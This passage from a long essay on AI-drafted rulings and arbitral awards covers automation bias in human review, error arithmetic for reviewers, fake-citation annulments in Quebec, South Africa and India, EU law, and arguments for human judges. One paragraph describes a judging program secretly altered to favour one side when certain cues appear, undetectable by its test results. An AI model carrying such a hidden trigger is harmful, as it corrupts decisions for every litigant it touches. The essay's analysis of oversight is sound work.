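The kind of mistake can also change when overall accuracy barely does. When students checked whether the creditor had requested more than it originally claimed, accuracy was 90 percent without the assistant and 91 percent with it. The published rates imply that students without the assistant missed 7 of 18 defects and wrongly rejected 13 valid requests, while students with it missed only one defect but wrongly rejected about 18 valid requests. A creditor whose valid request is rejected has to correct or explain the paperwork, but a debtor may pay too much if nobody notices an inflated request. So the assistant probably helped more on this question than the one-point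 difference in accuracy suggests. When checking the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 defects and those without it caught 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiment provides limited evidence about courts for several reasons. The participants were students, and experienced staff may be better at spotting a bad recommendation, or more inclined to skim. The students had more than twice as long per file as staff do, and they worked from an explicit checklist. They also used the assistant for only a few hours, but habits of reliance may take months to form. The files all came from one type of case, and most requirements concerned whether a document contained a particular fact. In the builder's dispute, a link to the owner's email would show what the owner wrote but not whether it amounted to an order.

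The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court. Stanford University (2026) announced in August that its researchers would also run real-world trials of AI error checks in Los Angeles eviction cases.

### When judges overrule a score

Judges have had criminal risk scores for much longer than AI-drafted rulings, and they often overrule the scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score produced a recommendation for either release without a deposit or cash bail, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of the cases where the judge hadn't seen it, and in 24.5 percent of the cases where the judge had.

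In about 70 percent of the cases where the judge departed from a visible recommendation, the judge required no deposit although the score recommended cash bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge better at identifying who would miss court or commit a crime. Following the score automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge made in this experiment, largely because the score recommended cash bail for too many people who would have appeared in court and committed no crime.

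However, Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial involved only one judge, who saw the score in alternate cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing from half the files, but come to rely on one that appears in every file. The judge might also stop trusting the score after seeing it fail. A trial that shows the score only some of the time can therefore give a wrong estimate of the effect of using it all the time.

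*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study of bail decisions in a big city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, was less favorable to judges. Lenient judges will see more released defendants miss court or be arrested again, without necessarily having misjudged anyone, so the study compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

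Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked which cases to overrule at random. Ten percent beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime. These explanations are tentative because the sample had only 62 judges, about six of whom beat the algorithm.

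*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that giving Virginia judges risk scores at sentencing changed the sentences but led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges may sometimes have departed from the tool because they had different aims. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, following it strictly would have meant longer sentences for young people, and judges often declined to follow it. But *Man and Machine* reports that judges also departed from the tool towards longer sentences for Black defendants, which is hard to defend as a different aim.

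Whether judges are harsher or more lenient than the score varies by place. The Wisconsin judge was more lenient, but according to Green, judges in several other American jurisdictions have often jailed people whose scores favored release. *Man and Machine* finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, and judges in Virginia used them less over time.

That is only mildly reassuring about draft decisions. A judge can glance at a score and then think about the defendant, but a draft award already contains findings and reasons, so an arbitrator who disagrees has to write new ones. A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the algorithm expects less blame if the defendant reoffends.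 An arbitrator might likewise find it safer to sign a doubtful draft than to depart from it and risk being blamed for a mistake.

### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems look safe. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green thinks all three approaches assume, against the evidence, that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Officials can then adopt a poor system because a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails.

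One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing judge to use a risk score called COMPAS. The court worried about errors and bias but considered the judge's discretion an adequate safeguard. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it mustn't change the sentence, and that if it does change the sentence, it needs to be good enough for that purpose. In another example, Detroit police arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

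One objection is that these reviewers had bad tools and that better design can make review work. Green concedes that some improvement is likely. The Los Angeles students, using an assistant built to make checking easy, did better than unassisted students and, on most requirements, better than the machine alone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, staff in Pennsylvania who screened reports of child neglect reduced an algorithm's racial disparity by allowing for its limitations.

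These successes are a reason to test review rather than assume that it works. Green's proposal would require a public agency to show evidence that its form of oversight improves decisions, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm. The American Arbitration Association is a private body, but the same demand would be reasonable for the AI Arbitrator. Complaints from the parties can't replace this evidence, because people rate brief and thorough reviews as equally fair.

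### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can make mistakes in both directions. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the machine's mistakes that the reviewer does not correct, and the second is new mistakes that the reviewer makes. The figures below are only an illustration. They assume a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of wrong drafts and introduces mistakes into 1 percent of right ones.

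| Wrong drafts before review | Mistakes that survive | Mistakes the reviewer adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.00% | 0.90% | 4.90% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% |

The same reviewer reduces errors by two-fifths when 5 percent of the drafts are wrong but increases them by two-fifths when 1 percent are. Review reduces errors only if the machine's error rate, *e*, is greater than *w*/(*w* + *c*), which is about 1.6 percent for this reviewer. So nobody can say whether review makes decisions more accurate without knowing *e*, and no error rate is public for products that draft awards and rulings.

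The Los Angeles results suggest that real reviewers may wrongly change more than 1 percent of right answers. Averaged over all seven requirements, the machine alone was right about 92.7 percent of the time and students using it about 93.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the students corrected at least half of the wrong recommendations, they must have wrongly changed nearly 3 percent or more of the right ones to end up at 93.7 percent. If they corrected exactly half, an assistant that erred less than about 5.5 percent of the time would have been more accurate without them. This is a rough estimate, since students' answers also supplied the benchmark, and requirements that a student ran out of time to check were automatically counted as satisfied. Staff who know the work might wrongly change fewer right answers.

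The formula also treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but they may change when the machine does. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Those with a poor AI learned to work with it better and improved, and recruiter and AI together may have done best when the AI was worse. If a machine errs once in 200 drafts, its reviewer has little reason to stay alert, and the remaining mistakes are probably the hardest to see. But reviewers who learn that a machine is very good may also leave more of its right answers alone.

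A reviewer who adds more mistakes than they remove may still be worth having if the mistakes they remove are more serious. A court might accept two needless requests for better paperwork to prevent one judgment on a debt that nobody owes. It could also try to lower *w* by requiring a written reason, or a second person's approval, for any change to a draft. But that makes justified changes harder too, and could put the same pressure on reviewers as the Chinese software that reports unusual judgments to a superior puts on judges.

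### Designs for review

One way to reduce the draft's influence is to have the arbitrator reach a view before opening it. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they first committed to a preliminary decision. Deciding first would also address the Los Angeles district attorney's concern that a draft ruling shapes the judge's position. But the draft would then save much less time, because the arbitrator would have to read the file properly. In a quicker version, the arbitrator would form a view only on the points that settle the case. In the builder's dispute, the arbitrator could read the emails and record whether they contain a written order, then see the software's analysis of that issue and explain any change of mind.

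Deciding before consulting the machine doesn't help if the machine then only supplies arguments for the decision. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe research in a Shenzhen court where judges chose the outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. Because the model's arguments always supported their decision, the judges could easily overlook errors in them. They suggest showing several of the model's answers side by side, since a single answer can anchor a reader even when it is bad. They also suggest that software highlight important passages in the full document rather than summarize it, so that the reader can still see the rest.

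Citations for each finding make wrong statements quicker to detect, as the Los Angeles experiment shows. They do less for omissions, because an omitted argument has no citation to check. A list of every argument and exhibit that the draft doesn't mention would help reviewers find omissions. Citations also help only if the reviewer opens them, which one arbitrator in Quebec did not do.

A human who reviews decisions only on appeal can spend hours on a few cases, with a party pointing to the alleged mistake, and can't change correct decisions that nobody challenges. This could suit a builder and an owner who both have lawyers and 20,000 dollars at stake, but it would protect debtors poorly. Suppose 1,000 default judgments include 40 that the court should have refused. Only 6 percent of debtors now respond when sued, and if the same share of those 40 objected, a human would review two or three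 of the mistakes. Green objects more generally that review on request puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask.

Courts and arbitration providers could also publish how often reviewers change drafts. A rate near zero would be a warning unless other evidence showed that the drafts were nearly always right. Any other rate is of little use in judging reviewers, because good and bad ones can change drafts equally often. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overruled it about equally often. Suppose that 5 percent of drafts are wrong. One reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrong drafts and introduces errors into 1 percent of the right ones, while another corrects 20 percent and introduces errors into 3.1 percent. Both change just under 4 percent of all drafts,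 but the first leaves 2.95 percent of decisions wrong and the second about 6.9 percent, which is more than the 5 percent that would be wrong without review. Publishing the rate could also tempt reviewers to make pointless edits to look careful.

Random audits with planted errors would measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which the change rate doesn't show. The court or provider would mix altered drafts in with the real ones, adding errors such as a wrong date, a missing argument or an inaccurate account of an email. It would record whether the reviewer noticed, and withdraw the altered draft before anyone could issue it. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Including drafts that experts have already confirmed as right would show how many correct drafts the reviewer makes wrong.

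Planting errors is especially useful when the machine rarely makes mistakes. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, an auditor would need about 10,000 real drafts to find 100 mistakes, and experts would have to recheck all of them. An auditor who plants 100 errors already knows where they are. If reviewers caught 60, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 50 and 70 percent. The test can't cover mistakes that nobody thought to plant, so experts would still need to decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the draft or the award.

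## What happens in law when a judge or arbitrator leaves the decision to AI?

A court may cancel the decision if the losing side can show that the judge or arbitrator left it to AI, but this is hard to show. In April 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award on this ground, apparently the first court anywhere to do so, after the arbitrator cited cases that don't exist. In South Africa, an appeal judge suspected that AI was behind another judge's errors but made no finding. A challenge in California failed before the court reached the question.

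The rule against delegating the decision is much older than AI. *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) quotes an 1853 Virginia judgment about arbitrators who had other people examine the accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers, which was reason enough to set the award aside. An arbitrator who let a nephew read the builder's emails and signed whatever the nephew wrote would break the same rule, though the nephew, unlike an AI, could be called as a witness.

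### Five missing authorities in Quebec

The Quebec case, like the builder's, depended on a formality in a contract. Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority, Santé Québec. Under the contract, Osman had to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The disagreement arose in 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, gave notice nearly three years later. The law normally allows three years to sue, so the arbitrator had to decide whether a contract could set a much shorter deadline. In August 2025 the arbitrator held that it could, and dismissed the claim.

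The award cited five authorities: a scholar's article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award. Neither side had mentioned any of them. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, the losing side looked for them and couldn't find them. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited the earlier award as an example of a 30-day limit set by contract, but the closest match was a decision about a 30-day limit in the Labour Code.

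Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). In the translated extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, the judgment starts from an old maxim that whoever decides must hear. The law guarantees each party a hearing by the person who decides, so people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's own decision and reasons. The missing authorities were the only ones the arbitrator relied on, since every other case in the award appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan therefore concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to review the result. He rejected the objection that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use, because a civil court needs only proof on a balance of probabilities.

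The false citations show that the arbitrator didn't check the sources, but they don't show that a machine chose the winner. The arbitrator might have decided that the deadline was valid and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it, as the judges in the Shenzhen research did with their own conclusions. The result is still defensible, because the parties had bargained for the arbitrator's reasons as well as a decision, and a search for real cases might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

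If the arbitrator had misread five real cases, the award would probably have stood, since courts seldom correct an arbitrator's errors of law. Sheehan instead treated the problem as a breach of the agreed procedure, which is one of the few grounds for annulment in Quebec. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the breach must be serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process, and the court also considers how it might have affected the award.

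The judgment states that using AI, or even citing a false reference, does not by itself void a decision, because the use may have been minimal or concerned a minor point. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm BLG, notes that Sheehan compared AI with the secretaries and law clerks who have long helped arbitrators and judges. Such help is allowed as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for the reasons. In the builder's case, the award would be safe if the arbitrator had software arrange the emails by date, but not if the builder could prove that the arbitrator signed a draft without reading it.

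Parts of the judgment's account of AI are out of date, though the annulment doesn't depend on them. The court describes programs that follow fixed logic to a predetermined result, which fits Expertius, the Mexican pension program, much better than a language model that can give different answers to the same question. The court also warns that anything a user types into an AI tool may later reach other users, which isn't true of the private systems that many courts now use.

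### A carmaker in a South African family case

In Johannesburg, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer appointed temporarily, ruled for the mother, then ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged this order before three judges. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers gave the judges a list of errors in the acting judge's reasons.

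The mother's lawyers agreed that the list of discrepancies was accurate. The High Court of South Africa's judgment in *FJL v TGO* (2026) refers to 11 discrepancies, though its table has 12. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments without acknowledgement. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon", did not exist. The acting judge had cited it to show that emotional and developmental harm to children is irreparable. According to Legalbrief's *Acting judge accused of using AI to prepare ruling*, the father's lawyers looked for the case because a carmaker seemed an odd party to a dispute of that kind.

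Two of the three judges upheld the order because moving the children in the middle of the school year would harm them, and declined to comment on AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the Volkswagen case. Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used it, leaving that question to a disciplinary body, which would hear the acting judge first. Opperman would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case if it had been possible to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine".

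That last statement is one judge's view of a situation that nobody had proved, and it doesn't bind other courts, as the law firm Webber Wentzel points out in *The right to a human judge*. It is often quoted as if the appeal court had ruled on the matter.

Opperman then decided the question again using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge, so the father lost even though he had proved the errors. An appeal court can decide a question again because it can apply the law itself. But the Quebec court was reviewing an award and could only annul it or let it stand, and it gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

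### How much false law is too much

India's Supreme Court took a much harder line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal had relied on six precedents to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The Supreme Court checked them and found that three didn't exist and that the passages quoted from the other three weren't in them. It held that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if only "an iota" of it enters the process and whether or not it affects the result.

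| Decision under challenge | What was false | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec award | All five authorities the arbitrator relied on | Annulled it |
| Indian insolvency ruling | Three invented cases, and invented passages in three real ones | Set it aside, with no view on who was right |
| South African school order | One invented case and about ten wrong references or quotations | Upheld it |

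The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check, but it is hard on the parties. The bank filed its application in 2023, and the tribunal had to start on it again in July 2026, although nobody had shown that the bank was wrong. Under the same rule, the South African children would have lost the order keeping them at their school, because of a case their mother's lawyers never cited. The South African approach spares the parties, but a careless judge's order stands if it happens to be right, so any deterrent has to come from discipline. Opperman sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation. The Law Society of South Africa's *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026) notes that Opperman considered the Indian decision and didn't follow it.

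The Quebec test of whether the false material was central seems the best of the three for arbitration. A court that can't decide the merits can save a sound award only by leaving it in place.

### What became of LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, claimed that the company behind the online shop Steam had used a monopoly to overcharge him by $3,266.72. An arbitrator heard his claim together with 22 others over ten days and rejected them all in a 29-page award. LaPaglia's lawyer asked a federal court in California to cancel the award on three grounds, including that the arbitrator had "outsourced" the decision to AI.

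The petition relied on circumstantial evidence. The award came 15 days after the last written argument, with Christmas in between, just as the arbitrator was due to leave for the Galápagos Islands. During a break in the hearing, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award stated several facts that were not in evidence, including that the gaming platform Roblox was innovating with horror elements. When a law clerk entered the paragraph about Roblox into ChatGPT, the reply was that AI had probably written it.

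Most of this evidence is weak. A person can write 29 pages in two weeks, and ChatGPT can't reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. The petition calls Roblox a children's game with no horror in it, but users have built plenty of horror games on the platform, so the sentence it objects to may be true. The unsupported facts are a better complaint. But they were unfair to LaPaglia because he had no chance to answer them, and that would be equally true if the arbitrator had found them by searching the web.

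In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without considering its merits, because the court had no power to hear the case. The petition raised no question of federal law. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and this award was for $0. Some reports still call the case pending, but there is no sign of an appeal. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June 2025.

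The ruling matters for small disputes, where a machine saves the most relative to the sum at stake. A builder with a $20,000 claim who suspected the arbitrator of signing an unread draft would normally have to go to a state court. State courts may soon have to consider the question. In September 2026 a dismissed kindergarten teacher in Massachusetts sued to have her arbitration redone, as Manganis (2026) reports in *Fired Teacher Says AI Tainted Review And Arbitration*. She had complained that her principal used AI to write her final evaluation, and she says the arbitrator then used AI to check the complaint.

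### The judge who told the parties

In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, said in a ruling that he had used AI to help produce it. Taxpayers had asked for documents from the tax authority, and McNall used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise both sides' papers. In an explanation quoted at length in Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he said that he had checked the summaries for accuracy and had not used AI for legal research. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments "has been entirely mine".

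This is close to what the arbitrator in Quebec might have been allowed to do. McNall used a private tool provided by the judiciary, so the papers stayed confidential. The case was suitable because it was a procedural request with no hearing, no witnesses and nobody's honesty in question. The parties had argued entirely in writing, so each could check the ruling against its own submissions for missing points. McNall also told them about the AI, so they didn't have to discover it from a citation they couldn't trace. Opperman surveyed Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found that judges may generally use AI for summaries if they verify them and remain responsible for the judgment.

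Readers still have to take McNall's word for what he disclosed, and even an accurate summary can leave something out. But a judge who publishes such a statement at least tells the losing party what to look for on appeal.

### What judges' own rules forbid

In March 2026, Australia's chief justices issued a new edition of their Guide to Judicial Conduct. Kyrou (2026), a speech by the head of Australia's largest tribunal, explains that under the guide judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making but may make "supportive uses" of it. The guide doesn't define these uses. Kyrou warns that an edit meant to improve clarity can change the legal meaning. For example, if the software shortened "the owner may have approved the wall" to "the owner approved the wall", the builder would win because the sentence would now state the approval as fact.

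Some Australian bodies are stricter. Kyrou's tribunal forbids its non-judicial members to use generative AI for guidance on the outcome, for any part of their reasons, or for feedback on reasons they have already written. Judges in New South Wales may not use it to analyse evidence before writing a judgment or to proofread the judgment afterwards, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. They therefore couldn't use Learned Hand as Los Angeles judges do. Delaware, Hong Kong, Canada and the Indian state of Kerala also forbid judges to delegate decisions, though their wording varies.

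Jurisdictions agree less on whether courts should tell the parties that they used AI. Colombia's guidelines require courts to disclose whether and how they used it in a decision. England's and New Zealand's guidelines don't. The English view is that judges needn't describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Guidelines that the Council of Europe adopted in December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling were prepared with the help of generative AI. A draft South African policy would go further by requiring judges to name the tool and what it contributed, according to press reports that Webber Wentzel cites.

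All these rules concern the conduct of judges. They don't bind arbitrators, and a judge's breach of one doesn't automatically undo the judgment.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, is exempt. Companies that supply high-risk systems must meet accuracy standards, build in automatic logs and design the systems so that a person can oversee and override them. Under the Act, that person must also be able to guard against automation bias.

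These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't expressly ban a machine from deciding a case. Its preamble says the final decision must remain a human activity, but a preamble guides how courts read a law and creates no duty on its own.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is already in force and comes closer to a ban. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A person who consents can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result. The right belongs to individuals, so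 it would protect the owner, and also the builder if they are a sole trader, not a company. Two such people in the EU could probably agree to let a machine decide as long as either could have a human review the decision. That arrangement is the fifth step of the ladder of automation.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when a human reviews a decision only nominally. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. Lenders decided whether to grant the loan, but the court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a decision might legally count as automated if the arbitrator nearly always signs the software's draft, although no court has yet applied the ruling to an arbitration.

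### An award with no human arbitrator

France has the clearest rule. Its code of civil procedure allows only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, to act as an arbitrator. If the contract names a company, the company may only organise the arbitration. Dutch and Portuguese law also describe arbitrators as natural persons. But the French rule is in the part of the code on domestic arbitration, and the part on international arbitration doesn't adopt it. So a French builder and a French owner can't appoint a program as arbitrator, while a French and a Brazilian company arbitrating in Paris face no equally explicit ban.

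A winner whose opponent keeps money abroad also needs a foreign court to enforce the award. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to do so unless one of a few exceptions applies. It doesn't define "arbitrator", and no court is known to have ruled on whether it covers an award that no human made.

One exception applies when the tribunal or the procedure didn't match what the parties agreed. Wolters Kluwer points out that the ground used in Quebec closely follows this one, so courts elsewhere may find the judgment persuasive. But the same argument can also support AI arbitration. The parties in Quebec had chosen a person and, on the court's findings, got software. If two companies knowingly choose software and get it, they have the tribunal they agreed on. Under the Convention, the law of the place of arbitration applies on this point only where the agreement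 doesn't address it.

Other exceptions are harder to avoid. The courts at the place of arbitration may have set the award aside, perhaps because their own law requires a human arbitrator. A foreign court can refuse to enforce an award that offends its country's public policy, and a judge who thinks only people can judge might well refuse on that ground. The loser could also argue that a program's output isn't an arbitral award, since the drafters in 1958 surely had human arbitrators in mind. An award made without a human arbitrator could probably be enforced in some countries if both parties had clearly chosen that arrangement, but few lawyers would advise a client to risk a large claim on it.

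Parties who want a machine alone to decide can instead agree by contract that its answer will fix what one owes the other, much as contracts already let a surveyor or a published price index determine a sum. In a building dispute, for example, if the owner then refused to pay, the builder would have to sue for breach of contract in an ordinary court, without the quick enforcement available for an arbitral award. The owner might also argue that the clause was unfair, which would matter most if the owner was a consumer who had never read it.

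### When the citations are real

Every challenge so far began with something in the text that looked wrong. In Quebec it was citations to cases nobody could find, in Johannesburg a mention of a carmaker, and in California a remark about horror games. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would notice the use of AI if it hadn't made such mistakes. Mostly they wouldn't. In India, even the first appeal tribunal repeated the six false precedents in its own decision without noticing that they were false.

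The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common delegation is. Suppose 1,000 arbitrators sign drafts they haven't read, 5 percent of the drafts cite an invented case, and losing parties discover half of those. Then 25 arbitrators are caught. If better software cuts the share of drafts with an invented case to 0.1 percent, there will be only one such draft, with an even chance of being discovered, although all 1,000 arbitrators are still signing without reading. Products that check every citation against a database help the parties but also remove the best evidence of delegation. The Indian rule wouldn't help here, because it punishes reliance on fake material and expressly excludes other uses of AI.

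Courts can sometimes cancel an award that gives no reasons. Carlton Fields' *Ninth Circuit vacates bizarre arbitration award in drug related employment termination dispute* describes an arbitrator who decided against the retailer Costco in an email, with no findings of fact or law, and resigned. The appeal court cancelled the award, remarking that for all it knew the arbitrator had flipped a coin. An arbitrator could now use a language model to write ten pages of competent reasons for a decision that was made by coin flip.

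A party who suspects that a judge or arbitrator left the decision to AI has few ways to prove it. Webber Wentzel explains that judges' deliberations in South Africa are confidential, and that a challenger must overcome a presumption that judges keep their oath. The American Arbitration Association's AI standards don't set out how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*.

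A duty to disclose the use of AI would make this easier, because a court could test what the judge or arbitrator said instead of trying to reconstruct what happened. But the duty would work best on honest people, since someone who signs unread drafts has a strong reason to hide it. Logs would be better evidence. Software that drafts awards could record when the arbitrator opened each exhibit, how long the draft was on screen and what changed before the signature. A judge could inspect the log privately to protect the arbitrator's deliberations. An arbitrator would find it hard to explain a log showing that he or she never opened the builder's emails, though a record that they were open for an hour wouldn't prove that anyone read them.

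### Why somebody has to sign

Even if the builder and the owner would both accept a machine's decision, they need a person to sign it if they want an ordinary award. The UNCITRAL model law requires arbitrators to sign, French law requires a human arbitrator in a domestic case, and a foreign court might refuse an award that no person has signed. So a company selling machine arbitration will hire people to sign, as the American Arbitration Association does for its AI Arbitrator, whatever its customers would prefer. The fact that these products include a human is therefore poor evidence of what the public wants.

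A signature alone doesn't meet the legal standard. The Quebec judgment requires the arbitrator to have actually decided the case, and under the SCHUFA ruling the result depends on how much the human relied on the machine. But a court that receives a signed award can't see the thinking behind it. An arbitrator who signed 20 awards in an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each, including time to read the two hundred emails in the builder's case. All 20 awards would probably be enforceable if their citations were real.

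## Is there a reason to keep a human judge even if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose a machine decides 95 cases in 100 correctly and human judges decide 90. Keeping the judges would mean five more wrong decisions in every hundred, so a human decision would need some other benefit that justifies the extra errors. It probably has one in criminal trials, and in cases that depend on a choice between values. The benefit is much smaller in a dispute like the builder's if both sides really chose the machine, and smaller still for people who could never afford a human decision.

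### Judging the result and not the process

Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* argues that a decision has no extra value because a human made it. On this view, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only as means to fair, sound and affordable results. A program therefore doesn't need to feel compassion. The panel in the persuasion test can be asked to pick the most compassionate opinions, and if the program wrote them, defendants will get compassionate sentences. The program also only has to match the average judge it would replace, since no court can hire only the best judges.

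The test then depends on whether persuading experts is good evidence of being right. Volokh thinks retired judges are hard to manipulate because they have spent decades listening to skilled persuaders. But they can still be sincerely persuaded by an unsound opinion. Suppose 80 of a program's 100 opinions are sound, and a panel accepts 90 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the unsound ones. The panel accepts 78 opinions, of which 72, or 92 percent, are sound. Now suppose a more eloquent program is right equally often but gets the panel to accept 80 percent of its unsound opinions. It scores higher on the test because the panel accepts 88 of its opinions, but only 82 percent of those are sound.

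Real experts can make this mistake, as the examiners in the Polish exam did at first. A program that picks whichever result it can defend most persuasively would make the problem worse. In another of Volokh's designs, the software writes an opinion for each possible result and the judge reads them all before choosing. This would help, because a judge who has just read the best case for the owner is harder to fool with a bad case for the builder.

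Volokh's main practical worry is security, because a hacker could alter a program to favour one side whenever certain cues appear in a case. Volokh points out that people can also bribe or threaten judges. But an altered program could corrupt decisions in every court that uses it, rather than only one judge's cases, and its excellent test results would not reveal the change.

### Someone to answer for the decision

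Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, replies to Volokh that people have reason to care how a decision is made. Someone looking for a spouse has reason to choose well, but also to make the choice personally, even if a parent would choose better. Similarly, people in court have reason to care whether the judge reached a decision because of the law or the decision just happens to agree with it. Tasioulas gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, which could be right nearly every time without having learned anything about the animals.

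A faithful explanation would meet that objection, but Tasioulas thinks a machine would still lack answerability. A judge commits to following the law, concludes that it requires this result and takes responsibility for saying so. The losing party can value that even if they think the judge is wrong. On this view, a program can't make such a commitment because it can't ask whether it should follow the law at all. The officials who introduced the program are answerable for it only in a general way, to everybody it affects, since none of them decided that this builder should go unpaid for this wall.

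Juries are an awkward case for this argument. They give no reasons, and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions, yet people accept their verdicts. Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, raises this point in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*. Stern suggests that people may object less to a machine's failure to give reasons than to its lack of any human moral framework. Stern adds that machines may compare better with judges in countries where politicians influence the courts, though the politicians might influence the machines as well.

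Tasioulas leaves open how much answerability should weigh against better results. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders preferred a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. They may value answerability, or they may hope for leniency. A builder who has wrongly lost 20,000 dollars might take little comfort in knowing that a human judge is answerable for the mistake.

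### Symbols without reasons

A more radical objection is that a machine's judgment would be defective even if it matched a good judge's word for word. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a monster that can predict the exact text of any judgment from patterns in earlier texts. If it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others. That explains the prediction but gives Tom no reason to pay. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no justification, but a judgment does, and even a bad justification has to be the right sort of answer to Tom's question. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every machine that works by correlation has the same defect, however advanced it is.

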